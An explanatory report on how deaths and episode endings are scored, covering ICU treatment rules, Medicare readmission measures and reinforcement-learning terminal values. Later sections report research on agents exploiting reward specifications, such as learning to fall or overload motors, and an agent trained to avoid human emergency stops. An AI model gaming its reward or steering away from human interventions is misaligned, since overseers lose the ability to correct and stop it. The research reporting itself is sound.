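| Doctors' actual pattern | 37 | 1,335 | 57 |
| Ventilate everybody | 28 | – | 1,401 (same as the benchmark for most) |

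Each learned rule beat its benchmark by an estimated 2 to 3 percentage points on always-survivors' outcomes, even in the worst case. But for more than nine in ten patients, each rule repeats its benchmark, because the data provide almost no evidence on whether ventilation improves these patients' organ scores.

The last row gives a small example of a score that improves because patients may die. A benchmark that ventilates everybody saves every protected patient, so a rule can match it only by ventilating every patient with any chance of being protected. The learned rule withheld ventilation from 28 people. Huang and Jiang explain that it slightly violated the survival constraint, which produced gains no permitted rule could have achieved.

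"Survival" in this dataset means both being alive and having a recorded SOFA score at 48 hours. The analysis therefore counts a living patient with a missing score as a death, which turns censoring into a terminal event. If ventilated patients are more likely to have their scores recorded, ventilation will appear to save more lives than it does.

### The people outside the always-survivor group

The main objection to both objectives is that a treatment rule matters most to the people whose survival it changes, and an average over always-survivors excludes them by definition. *Causal Inference for All* adds that always-survivors tend to be healthier than other patients and that no one can identify them. Doctors who follow advice based on always-survivors will therefore also apply it to people it may harm.

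Defenders have a good reply to part of this. An organ score under two treatments can be compared only for someone who would have a score under both, and a patient who lives with ventilation and dies without it would have only one. But this only limits what the comparison can cover. It is no reason to choose treatments by that comparison alone, and both papers accept that survival has to be taken into account somewhere.

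Restricting the rule to patients with at least a 95% chance of being always-survivors reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Among 1,000 patients at exactly 95%, 50 would die under at least one of the options. If ventilation would save 20 of them, a rule that withholds it from everyone improves the other patients' organ scores but lets those 20 die, and the objective doesn't count their deaths.

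The survival floor is stronger protection, but it only requires a rule to save as many protected patients as the benchmark does. If the benchmark is "ventilate nobody," which saves none of them, every rule satisfies the constraint. Exceeding the floor doesn't improve a rule's score. A rule that saves 50 more people than current practice scores no better than one that only matches it, if always-survivors do equally well under both. How well protected patients recover after surviving also has no effect on the score.

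*Causal Inference for All* proposes quantities that cover the whole population by dividing each person's time into two periods. The *guaranteed* period is how long the person would live under either treatment, and the *extended* period is the extra time that only the better treatment gives. A man who would live six months on one drug and twelve on another has six guaranteed months and six extended months. Everyone has a guaranteed period, however short, so no one is excluded. The paper also extends separable effects to all patients by following them for as long as they would live with the survival-related part of the treatment held fixed.

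It applies these to a trial that compared docetaxel plus estramustine with mitoxantrone plus prednisone in 487 men with advanced prostate cancer. The trial scored quality of life from 0 to 100.

| Quantity | Estimated advantage of the docetaxel combination | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors, at one year | 5.99 points | −4.41 to 10.43 |
| Guaranteed period, last measurement | 4.28 | −3.17 to 9.13 |
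| Guaranteed period, average | 1.47 | −2.41 to 3.62 |
| Separable effect for everyone, average | −0.66 | −3.21 to 1.44 |

Every interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that either combination gave men a better life. But the estimates do vary considerably with which effect is being estimated. About 5 points is a common threshold for a difference patients would notice, and only the always-survivor estimate exceeds it.

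The new quantities have drawbacks too. Nobody can observe how long the same man would have lived on each drug, so experiments can't check the guaranteed and extended periods any more than they can check always-survivor status. Experiments could check the separable version, but only if someone found a way to give the two parts of the chemotherapy separately, and for now that split is hypothetical.

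Covering everyone also doesn't guarantee a good objective. Over the first year, the docetaxel combination gave men an estimated 0.05 more years of life, or a little over two weeks. Quality of life was measured as the change from each man's starting level, added up over time in score-years (one score-year is one point for one year). The combination's advantage in the guaranteed period was 1.67 score-years. In the extended period the sum was −0.62, because the men's quality of life had fallen below its starting level. The total, 1.05, is the figure the paper reports for the ordinary method of adding up each man's quality of life for as long as he lived.

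By these estimates, the ordinary method removes more than a third of the drug's advantage because men lived longer on it. Quality of life stops declining at death, so the sum counts dying as better than living with a decline. The −0.62 is very uncertain (interval −1.39 to 2.13), but any treatment that adds months of life with quality below the starting level will lose points this way.

If analysts count quality of life itself instead of the change in it, the same extra weeks add 1.60 score-years. Only the scale's zero point is different, and it determines whether a month of reduced health is worth more or less than no month at all.

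## Scoring the terminal event with composites, time alive and paired penalties

A penalty for readmissions also needs a zero point, a number for how bad a death is compared with a readmission. Leaving deaths out sets that number at zero. In *The hospital readmissions reduction program* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2019), Wadhera, Yeh and Joynt Maddox suggested three ways for Medicare to include deaths. It could judge hospitals only on the part of the 30 days when each patient is alive, combine deaths and returns to the hospital in one outcome, or make the financial incentive to prevent deaths larger than the incentive to prevent readmissions. The first would still put hospital B ahead of hospital A.

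The table scores the two hospitals under versions of these three methods and two others. The scores assume that a readmission lasts five days, that deaths occurred on day 15 on average, and that no readmitted patient died. The fines also assume that a model predicts 190 readmissions and 100 deaths at each hospital. The fine is $53,000 per excess readmission, as in the earlier Medicare example, and twice that per excess death.

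| Measure | Formula | Hospital A | Hospital B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission alone | Readmissions ÷ patients | 20.0% | 18.0% | B |
| Composite outcome | (Readmissions + deaths) ÷ patients | 28.0% | 30.0% | A |
| Days alive and out of hospital | 30 − days in hospital − days dead, averaged over patients | 27.8 | 27.3 | A |
| Events per time alive | Readmissions ÷ days alive | 6.9 per 1,000 days | 6.4 per 1,000 days | B |
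| Win ratio | Pairs won ÷ pairs lost | 1.14 | 0.88 | A |
| Paired fines | Price × excess readmissions + price × excess deaths | $530,000 | $2,120,000 | A |

### What a death should weigh

A composite outcome doesn't have to treat a death and a readmission as equally bad. With a weight *w* on each death, the score is:

*(readmissions + w × deaths) ÷ patients*

Hospital A then has 200 + 80*w* points per 1,000 patients and hospital B has 180 + 120*w*. They tie when *w* is 0.5, so A does better if a death counts for more than half a readmission. The tie is at 0.5 because half of B's 40 extra deaths prevented a readmission. If all 40 had prevented one, the tie would be at 1. A death can prevent at most one counted readmission, so it always makes the score worse when *w* is above 1.

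Discouraging hospitals from taking risks with patients' lives requires a much larger weight on deaths. Suppose a patient comes back short of breath, would survive if admitted, and has a 10% chance of dying if sent home. Admission adds 1 point to the hospital's total, while sending the patient home adds 0.1 × *w* on average. The hospital therefore scores better by sending the patient home unless a death counts for at least 10 readmissions. If the risk of death is 1%, the weight has to exceed 100 for admission to score better. But at a weight of 100, hospital A's 80 deaths contribute 8,000 points and its 200 readmissions only 200, so the composite almost entirely measures mortality.

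Weighting deaths and readmissions equally can also hide opposite differences between hospitals. In an example from Glance and colleagues, a hospital with 3% mortality and 5% readmissions gets the same composite score as one with 5% mortality and 3% readmissions. They say the two are clearly not equivalent, but point out that judging by readmissions alone would make the hospital with more deaths look better. Publishing both rates next to the composite would let readers see the difference, though a fine based on the composite would still be the same for both hospitals.

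The length of follow-up also matters, because the more common event has more influence on the total. Glance and colleagues counted readmissions for only seven days so that readmissions and deaths in the hospital would be about equally common. Counting readmissions for thirty days would have made deaths a smaller part of the same "equal" composite.

### Days alive and out of hospital

Counting days still assigns a weight to death, because it treats a day dead as exactly as bad as a day in hospital. If each readmission lasts five days, a death on the day of discharge counts as much as six readmissions, a death on day 15 as much as three, and a death on day 25 as much as one.

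A death by itself can't raise a patient's count of days alive and out of hospital, because every day after death is lost, while a day alive is lost only if the patient spends it in the hospital. But refusing to admit a patient can raise the count. Suppose a patient becomes very ill on day 25 of a 30-day follow-up and would survive with five days in the hospital. Admission gives a count of 25. If the hospital turns the patient away and the patient dies at home on day 28, the count is 28. A longer follow-up makes refusal much less attractive, since over 90 days the early death would remove 62 days from the count.

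If the count starts at discharge, a hospital can also improve its score by delaying discharge. That may be good care for a patient who is still unstable, but it moves hospital days out of the measure without reducing them. Starting the count at admission prevents this.

The averages are also easy to misread. Hospital A's lead comes from 40 deaths, but it sounds trivial when expressed as half a day per patient.

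### Dividing by time alive

Hospital B still scores better when the analyst divides readmissions by days alive. Its 120 deaths reduce its total from 30,000 days to 28,200, while A's 80 deaths reduce A's total to 28,800. This makes B's rate 8% lower than A's, instead of 10%. Even if all the deaths had occurred on the day of discharge, B would still have the lower rate, because the result would match the earlier calculation that excluded patients who died (20.5% for B and 21.7% for A).

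This method stops giving a hospital credit for the days after a patient's death, but it doesn't penalize the hospital for the death itself. It assumes that, had the patient lived, those days would have been like other patients' days.

The Heart Failure Society of America made a similar objection to a CMS measure for doctors, which divides heart failure patients' cardiovascular admissions by their time alive. In *All-Cause Admissions and Readmissions Spring 2021 Cycle* (2021), a memo from the National Quality Forum, which evaluates such measures, the society complains that counting hospitalizations rewards doctors whose patients die without being admitted. CORE, which developed the measure, replied that it doesn't favor doctors with higher mortality. Patients who die tend to have more admissions that year, and they stop adding time to the denominator when they die, so a doctor gets a better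 score by keeping patients alive and out of the hospital.

That is true of patients who recover well, but a patient who survives and then needs admissions more often than the doctor's other patients raises the rate. CORE points out that dying patients have more admissions, so many of the patients a doctor narrowly saves would probably be in this group. Risk adjustment helps only as far as the records show how sick these patients were.

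### Excess days in acute care

CMS's measure of *excess days in acute care* also adjusts for time alive. NQF's *Measure Worksheet* gives the rules for the heart failure version. In the 30 days after discharge, an emergency visit that ends with the patient going home counts as half a day. CMS converts the hours of an observation stay into half-days, rounding up, and counts each day of an unplanned readmission as a full day. It includes all repeat visits but excludes any days after the 30th.

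A statistical model first estimates whether a patient will have any such days and then how many. The score is:

*100 × (predicted days per patient − expected days per patient)*

As in the readmission measure, the expected number is for an average hospital with the same mix of patients. A hospital with 1.40 predicted days and 1.25 expected days per discharge has 15 excess days per 100 discharges. From July 2016 to June 2019, the median hospital with at least 25 admissions had 2.3 excess days per 100 discharges. A tenth of hospitals had about −25 or lower, and another tenth had about 36 or higher.

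CORE designed the measure partly to stop hospitals from relabeling readmissions as observation stays. It reduces the incentive to do that, since a two-day observation stay counts against a hospital as much as a two-day readmission. But treating someone in the emergency department still counts against the hospital much less than a five-day admission.

The model accounts for deaths using *exposure time*, the number of days each patient survives, up to 30. Suppose the expected amount of acute care is 0.05 days for each day alive, or 1.5 days over the full 30. A patient who dies at home on day 10 without using any care has 0.5 expected days, so the hospital does half a day better than expected. If the patient had instead lived and used the expected one day of care over the next 20 days, the hospital would still have done half a day better than expected, so the death doesn't change its result.

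But if the same patient had lived and spent five days in the hospital, the hospital's result would have been 3.5 days worse than expected. The death therefore improves the hospital's total by four days. Adjusting for how sick the patient was can't prevent this, because the model explains less than 3% of the variation in days of care. Exposure time accounts for the time lost to death, but the death itself adds nothing to the score. A member of the forum's methods panel nevertheless wrote that exposure time lets the measure "account for the potential of death as a competing variable".

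CMS publishes hospitals' excess days for heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia. The measure is part of its Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program, which, according to CMS (2026), reduces payments to hospitals that don't meet its reporting requirements. A bad score doesn't trigger that reduction. *Predicting Hospital Overall Quality Star Ratings in the USA*, which uses data from 2014 to 2017, lists the heart attack and pneumonia versions among the measures used in CMS's hospital star ratings.

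CMS is expanding the measure. In July 2026 it adopted a version for diabetes, starting with fiscal 2029 payments. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that the excess-days measures will add Medicare Advantage patients and use two years of data. A version for outpatient procedures is at an earlier stage. Acumen's *Outpatient Excess Days in Acute Care (EDAC) Technical Expert Panel (TEP) Meeting* (2026) describes a discussion of which patients to include and how long to follow them. Medicare's readmission fines still depend only on readmissions.

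### Ranking outcomes by severity

The *win ratio*, a method from clinical trials, compares every patient in one group with every patient in the other. The analyst compares each pair on the worst outcome first, so if one patient died and the other lived, the survivor's group wins the pair. If both lived but only one was hospitalized, the other patient's group wins. Full versions also compare when events happened, but yes-or-no outcomes are enough for the two hospitals.

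Of the million pairs, Hospital A wins 240,000 (110,400 on death and 129,600 on readmission) and Hospital B wins 210,400 (70,400 on death and 140,000 on readmission). The other 549,600 are ties. A's win ratio is 240,000 ÷ 210,400, or 1.14.

The method requires a judgment about which outcome is worse, but not by how much. This ranking is easier to agree on than a weight, but also easier to misread. Fewer readmissions can make up for more deaths, because most pairs tie on death and readmission then decides them, but a reader may think that ranking death first rules this out.

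For example, hospital C has 100 deaths, 100 readmissions and 800 patients with neither. It has 20 more deaths than A, but wins 232,000 pairs against A's 164,000. With yes-or-no outcomes, the gap in wins between two hospitals is proportional to:

*(1 + average readmission rate) × difference in death rates + (1 − average death rate) × difference in readmission rates*

For hospitals A and B, this treats a death as equal to 1.19 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.3 readmissions. So the win ratio does weight death, but the event rates determine the weight. The weight is also far too small to discourage a hospital from sending home the breathless patient with a 10% risk of dying.

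### Separate fines for deaths and readmissions

Keeping two measures avoids hiding one outcome inside the other. A simple pair of fines is:

*p<sub>R</sub> × (readmissions − expected readmissions) + p<sub>D</sub> × (deaths − expected deaths)*

*p<sub>R</sub>* and *p<sub>D</sub>* are the prices of an excess readmission and an excess death, and a negative difference counts as zero. Hospital A has 10 excess readmissions and pays $530,000. Hospital B has 20 excess deaths, so it pays more than A if the price of a death is above $26,500, half the price of a readmission.

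Paired penalties express the value judgment as a ratio between two penalties, which anyone can read and dispute. Medicare currently puts far more money at stake over readmissions than over deaths. Wadhera and colleagues' third suggestion would make the incentive to prevent deaths the larger of the two.

A high price on deaths still has no effect where the fine doesn't apply. If the expected number of deaths at each hospital is 120 instead of 100, hospital B has no excess deaths and pays nothing, whatever *p<sub>D</sub>* is. A hospital with fewer deaths than expected could let deaths rise to the expected number without being fined, while saving money on readmissions. A hospital that has already reached the maximum fine for deaths also pays nothing for another death. Charging for every death, or paying a bonus for each one below the expected number, would close both gaps.

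The two measures also have to cover the same patients and days. Medicare counts deaths for 30 days from admission but readmissions for 30 days from discharge. Someone who spends ten days in the hospital and dies at home 25 days after discharge appears in neither count.

### How much the rankings change

In the New York study of 344,565 admissions, Glance and colleagues compared hospitals' results on readmissions with their results on the composite. Agreement was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.75), where 1 would mean identical results. It was 0.72 for heart failure, 0.71 for pneumonia and 0.53 for heart attacks. For heart attacks, only 3 of 188 hospitals were rated better or worse than average on readmissions alone, compared with 23 on the composite.

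That composite counted only deaths before discharge, because the New York records didn't include deaths at home. The composite therefore helps hospitals that keep frail patients alive long enough to leave, but it can't detect a hospital whose patients die in the following weeks. Glance and colleagues expect that including those deaths would make the two sets of results differ more.

A second study, Papanicolas (2020), *Is mortality readmissions bias a concern for readmission rates*, found a smaller effect in Medicare claims for about 2.4 million patients with the same three conditions. It estimated readmission risk separately for patients who survived the 30 days after admission and for those who died, and the estimated rates differed by 5% to 8% on average. Including both groups changed the likely penalty status of 9% of hospitals. These changes appeared random across types of hospital,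 and Papanicolas considers the bias low because few of these patients die.

The random pattern is reassuring about fairness between groups such as rural and urban hospitals, but individual hospitals can still pay undeserved fines. To get the 9%, the study estimated how many readmissions the patients who died would have had, which is close to the hypothetical strategy in the drug regulators' guideline. It did not count their deaths as bad outcomes, so it can't show how many fines would change if Medicare counted them.

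Switching from readmissions to excess days would change more results. ACP Hospitalist Weekly's *Excess days in acute care may improve performance measurement for hospitals* (2020) summarizes a study in which Wadhera's group compared the performance of 3,173 hospitals in the fiscal 2019 penalty program under the two measures. The group measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Physician's Weekly reports that kappa was 0.45 for heart failure, 0.37 for heart attacks and 0.50 for pneumonia, and that more than a quarter of hospitals would change penalty status.

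The excess-days measure doesn't penalize death either, so those changes come from counting emergency visits, observation care and the length of each stay. Some of the changes are probably noise. When CORE randomly split each hospital's heart failure patients into two groups, the excess-days scores from the two groups had an agreement of only 0.53. The correlation between excess days and the readmission measure was 0.57. So a hospital's excess-days score matches its readmission score about as closely as it matches an excess-days score from a different group of its patients.

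None of the three studies tested the joint outcome that Wadhera and colleagues proposed, which includes deaths both during and after the hospital stay. They also asked CMS to evaluate any change carefully. CMS has since added sepsis to the program but hasn't adopted a joint outcome.

### Deaths that are not failures of care

Any fix that penalizes death needs a rule for which deaths count. A patient with end-stage heart failure may choose hospice care and die at home, as planned, two weeks after discharge. A composite counts that death as a failure, and a count of days alive and out of hospital excludes the rest of the month. Penalizing hospitals for such deaths could lead them to press dying people into treatment they don't want, or to avoid admitting them.

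Better risk adjustment would reduce the second danger. Wadhera and colleagues recommend adding frailty, daily functioning and earlier hospital use to Medicare's readmission models. These factors would matter even more in a measure that counted deaths, because a hospital that took in very frail patients would otherwise seem to have harmed them.

Excluding even a small number of hospice patients can reverse a result. Suppose 30 of hospital B's 120 deaths were among hospice patients and none of A's were. Without them, B's composite is 270 of 970, or 27.8%, slightly better than A's 28.0%. A hospital could therefore improve its score by moving very sick patients into hospice early.

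CMS worried about this before it began publishing mortality rates, according to *Association of hospice utilization and publicly reported outcomes following hospitalization for pneumonia*. The rates it published from 2008 excluded only patients who had entered hospice before admission or on their first day. That rule leaves a hospital little time to reclassify patients, but the death of a patient who chooses hospice on the fourth day and dies as expected still counts against the hospital.

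## Setting the value of ending an episode in reinforcement learning

A readmission measure that ignores deaths gives them a value of zero. In reinforcement learning, the end of a run, also called an *episode*, likewise has a value of zero unless the designer sets another.

Most training programs estimate the *value* of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there on. After every step, the program moves its estimate toward a target:

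*target = reward for the step + γ × estimated value of the next state*

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size. The learning target for a step is its reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. When a step ends the episode, the program usually drops the second term. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, notes that popular software libraries do this because zero seems to carry no information. But the target would be the same for an agent that entered an absorbing state and received no reward there forever, so a designer who doesn't set a terminal value has chosen a reward of zero for every later step.

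Another choice is to treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state with a reward of *r* per step. Its value is *r* ÷ (1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a reward of −0.05 per step gives a value of −5.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant *c* to every reward adds *c* ÷ (1 − γ) to the return of every policy. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that this changes no preference between actions. If the episode ends after *T* steps and the absorbing state still pays zero, the policy gains only:

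*c* × (1 − γᵀ) ÷ (1 − γ)

Adding a constant to the reward at every step before termination changes the return by an amount that grows with the episode length *T*, so a positive constant favors long episodes and a negative one favors short episodes. Adding the same constant to the absorbing state's reward removes this effect.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with a reward of −1, and finishing it adds a reward of 5. The agent can quit at any time. Without discounting, the return is −5 for finishing and 0 for quitting immediately, so quitting is better. A designer who notices this might raise each step's reward by 2, to +1. The table shows the returns at γ = 0.99.

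| Rewards | Quit at once | Finish after ten steps | Never end | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, 0 after the end | 0 | −5.0 | −100 | Quit |
| +1 per step, 0 after the end | 0 | 14.1 | 100 | Never end |
| +1 per step, +2 per step after the end | 200 | 195.0 | 100 | Quit |

When each step gives a reward of +1 and ending gives 0, the agent gets the highest return by standing next to the finish and never crossing it. Only a finishing bonus above 100 would change that. In the bottom row, every reward is 2 higher than in the top row, including those after the end, so every return is 200 higher and the agent quits again.

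The designer needs to set a separate value for quitting. With a penalty of 1 point per step, finishing is best if the penalty for quitting is more than 5.04 points. But if that penalty is more than 100 points, the agent will never give up on an impossible task, because trying forever loses only 100 points.

Between those limits, the exit value determines the longest task worth attempting. A task of *n* steps has a return of −100 + 105 × 0.99ⁿ. With an exit value of −30, the agent finishes tasks of up to 40 steps and immediately quits longer ones.

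Kobayashi tested shifting the rewards on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to keep upright. The episode ends if the pendulum falls. With the original rewards, which are always positive, one algorithm scored 5,501 on average. After Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, the same algorithm scored 36 on the original scale, or about four steps of balancing. A second algorithm's score fell from 8,662 to 36.

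Kobayashi describes this as a failure to learn the best policy, reasoning that adding a constant to the reward shouldn't change which policy is best. That is true only if the value after the episode ends shifts too. When every step gives a negative reward and the value after a fall is zero, falling quickly is very likely the best policy, and the agents learned it.

The same thing happened with a real robot, a chain of five joints that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. Its rewards were always negative, and an episode ended if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after the end of an episode was zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible.

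Kobayashi's remedy deliberately underestimates the value after an ending. This raised the first algorithm's pendulum scores to 8,003 with the original rewards and 6,020 with the shifted ones. The remedy is a sensible default when most endings are failures. When an ending means success, it makes the agent keep searching for something better, and in one test on a reaching task it did somewhat worse than the usual value of zero.

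A similar mistake can come from *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for progress. The standard method gives each state a potential Φ and adds a reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at every step. Over a run that never ends, these rewards cancel out except for the starting state's potential, which is the same for every policy. If the run ends at step *T*, *PlatoLTL* (2026) shows that an extra term, γᵀΦ(final state), remains. A delivery robot that gains potential by approaching a customer's door would keep most of it after falling over on the doorstep. *PlatoLTL* removes this term by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

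Adding a constant *c* to every reward is a special case of shaping. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it is equivalent to giving every state a potential of *c* ÷ (γ − 1). Because final states also get this nonzero potential, the added constant can change the best policy.

### The universal agent that seeks or avoids death

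*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a similar result for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent that no computer can run. AIXI predicts its next observation by averaging over all the programs that might be generating its observations, with more weight on simpler ones. Some of those programs stop producing output, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1.

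When the probabilities add up to less than 1, Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no action. If they add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying at that step. The formula for expected return multiplies the return from each possible future by its probability, so the missing 10% contributes nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if it had a 10% chance of entering an absorbing state that gives zero reward forever.

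Death has a value of zero, so it is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows the true probabilities avoids any action that brings certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that brings certain, immediate death whenever one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore be enough to make an agent that avoids death seek it.

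An agent that has to learn about its environment never observes its own death, so each time it survives a risky step, its experience fits a safe environment slightly better than a dangerous one. On the path it follows, AIXI's estimate of the risk of dying falls to zero in the long run, however high the real risk is. It can still believe that other actions would kill it, because if it has always avoided a cliff, its survival gives it no evidence about what happens to agents that jump.

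Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since an agent trained this way would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find out how. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

The missing probability can represent ignorance instead of death, as in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), because a program that stops predicting may be a poor model of a world that carries on. Their proposed agent assigns the missing probability to whichever continuation would be worst. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, so the agent values every policy just as it would under the death interpretation.

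The two interpretations can disagree when the lowest reward isn't zero. In one of their examples, a safe action gives 1 point and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the run each time. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation gives 1 point per step, the lowest reward available, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

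The ignorance interpretation also keeps the agent's behavior the same when a constant is added to every reward, because the value of the worst continuation shifts with the others. With rewards between −1 and 0, the agent would assume −1 per step after any gap in its predictions, so it would have no reason to seek such gaps. This makes its behavior less arbitrary but not necessarily safer. In the risky example, an agent that treated the gap as ignorance would be badly wrong if the run did end. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

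### Learned rewards

Many programs learn a reward from examples of good behavior, which can introduce an unintended bias toward or against ending the episode. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator network estimates the probability *D* that a step came from an expert and not from the agent. The agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. Two common reward formulas were −log(1 − *D*), which is always positive, and log *D*, which is always negative. If the reward is zero after the episode ends, the positive formula encourages the agent to prolong the episode and the negative one encourages it to end the episode early, whatever the expert did.

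Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how much of GAIL's apparent success could come from this bias. They fixed *D* at 0.5, so the agent earned the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from the expert. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose run ends if it gets into a bad position, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score.

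The positive formula did harm when the task was to finish quickly. In an example from the same paper, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move before finishing. At γ = 0.99, this detour lowers the return only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the last one. With a fully trained discriminator, the ratio would be about 63%, so the detour would raise the return.

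Their solution was to have the discriminator learn a reward for the end as well. Discriminator-Actor-Critic adds an absorbing state, with a marker to identify it, to every expert or agent run that ends. If *rₐ* is the learned reward for being in that state, the last step of a run is worth:

*reward for the last step + γ × rₐ ÷ (1 − γ)*

The absorbing state becomes attractive if experts reach it more often than the agent does, and unattractive if they reach it less often. On simulated tasks with a robot arm, an agent with the positive formula and no learned absorbing state failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the learned absorbing state, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

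A single absorbing state is not enough when a run can end in several ways. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested agents in a room with four colored doors. Opening any door ends the run, but only the red door counts as success. Their version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as choosing a door at random, probably because every door leads to the same absorbing state.

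They called the pull toward staying *survival bias* and the pull toward leaving *termination bias*. To avoid both, they proposed a "neutral" reward, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for others. In the four-door room, it succeeded in 97% of its 60 test runs, compared with 93% of 60 for the always-negative formula, a difference of about two runs. The gap was larger in two other environments.

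The neutral formula can still favor ending the run during the early stages of training. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined it as part of another method and found that the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's steps at that stage, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the run early. Jena and colleagues tested the formula only on tasks with a goal to reach, not on tasks where the agent has to keep going.

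When rewards are learned from human comparisons of clips of the same length, the comparisons can't determine whether ending an episode is attractive. People choose the better of two clips of behavior, and a program fits rewards that explain their choices. Adding 10 to the reward for every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the new rewards explain the choices just as well, but they give the agent more reason to keep the episode going.

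In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that these programs often learn the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the value of the best action available. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and worse actions have negative advantages. Using exact advantages as rewards is harmless, because the best policy collects zero at every step and ending early can't improve on that.

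When estimated advantages are used as rewards, small errors in them can determine whether the best policy ever ends the episode. Without discounting, if some loop of actions returns the agent to its starting state with a gain of even 0.01, the best policy is never to end. If every loop loses points, the best policy always ends. Knox and colleagues compared two agents in 1,080 simulated trials. One used the estimated advantages as rewards, and the other took the action with the highest advantage. Their scores differed in 75 trials, and the loop rule correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of them.

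Knox and colleagues partly address this by including clips that continue past the end of the episode, with a reward of zero for every step in the absorbing state. This determines the constant, but they warn that an arbitrary bias often remains. They also note that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems had treated each reply as a separate one-step task. A constant has no effect there, because it changes the reward for every possible reply by the same amount. It could matter if training adds up rewards over a conversation that the model can end.

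### Endings in recent systems

Researchers still correct for these biases by hand. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes shifting a learned reward for robots that handle objects so that it is always negative. With positive rewards, the robot would keep collecting them and never complete the task. The shift works when every ending is a success. If dropping the object also ended the run, the negative rewards would encourage the robot to drop it.

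*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies runs that end when a human expert presses an emergency stop. Treating the stop as a true ending made interventions less frequent, even when the reward added during fine-tuning was always zero. But the agent then prioritized avoiding interventions over everything else, and its success rate collapsed. The paper instead treats the stop as a cut-off imposed from outside and still counts the estimated value of the next state.

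Contrastive reinforcement learning, a newer training method, has the same bias without an explicit reward. The agent learns to reach goals by using the states it later reached as examples of success. If a run crashes after *L* steps, only 1 − γᴸ of its discounted future takes place. At γ = 0.99, that is about 10% for a crash after 10 steps and 95% for one after 300. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) show that the standard method scales both up to 100%, which gives far too much weight to short runs that end in a crash.

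Li and colleagues' correction weights each example by the share of its future that took place, and lowers the score of actions that tend to precede an early crash. In nine of 12 simulated robot tasks, agents with the correction spent clearly more time at the goal than agents without it. In the other three, they spent at least about as much. Li and colleagues considered treating failure as an absorbing outcome but decided against it, partly because no one would ask the agent to reach failure as a goal.

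### Paying for each kind of ending

The most direct remedy is to assign an explicit reward to each ending. Programs that learn treatments from intensive care records often get a bonus if the patient survives and an equal penalty if the patient dies. *medR* (2026) reports that earlier work on sepsis and ventilation used +100 and −100. If the program receives no other rewards, a death can't improve its score by ending a series of negative rewards. Pain treatment needs a penalty for death because a patient who has died has no more pain to record. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) adds a separate penalty for death at the last step.

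A reward that comes only at the end gives the program little to learn from, so many designers add smaller rewards along the way. These are hard to balance against the final reward. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) tried a final reward based on how many days patients spent off the ventilator. A large final reward made the short-term rewards irrelevant. With a small one, the program didn't connect the outcome to earlier decisions unless the discount factor γ was high.

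Discounting can also make a reckless policy score higher than a safe one. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At γ = 0.99, certain success after 100 steps is worth 0.37, while a policy that immediately succeeds 40% of the time and immediately fails otherwise is worth 0.40. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that setting γ to 1 makes the expected return equal to the probability of success. If every episode has the same length and gives a reward only at its last step, the discount doesn't affect which policy is best.

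Success, failure and giving up usually need separate values. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), which trains a language model to treat sepsis, gives a reward of 15 for survival, −15 for death, and −5 if the model keeps querying a simulated patient and never reaches a decision. If such a run gets no other final reward, and the smaller rewards along the way are ignored, stalling has a higher expected reward than treating a patient whose chance of survival is below one in three.

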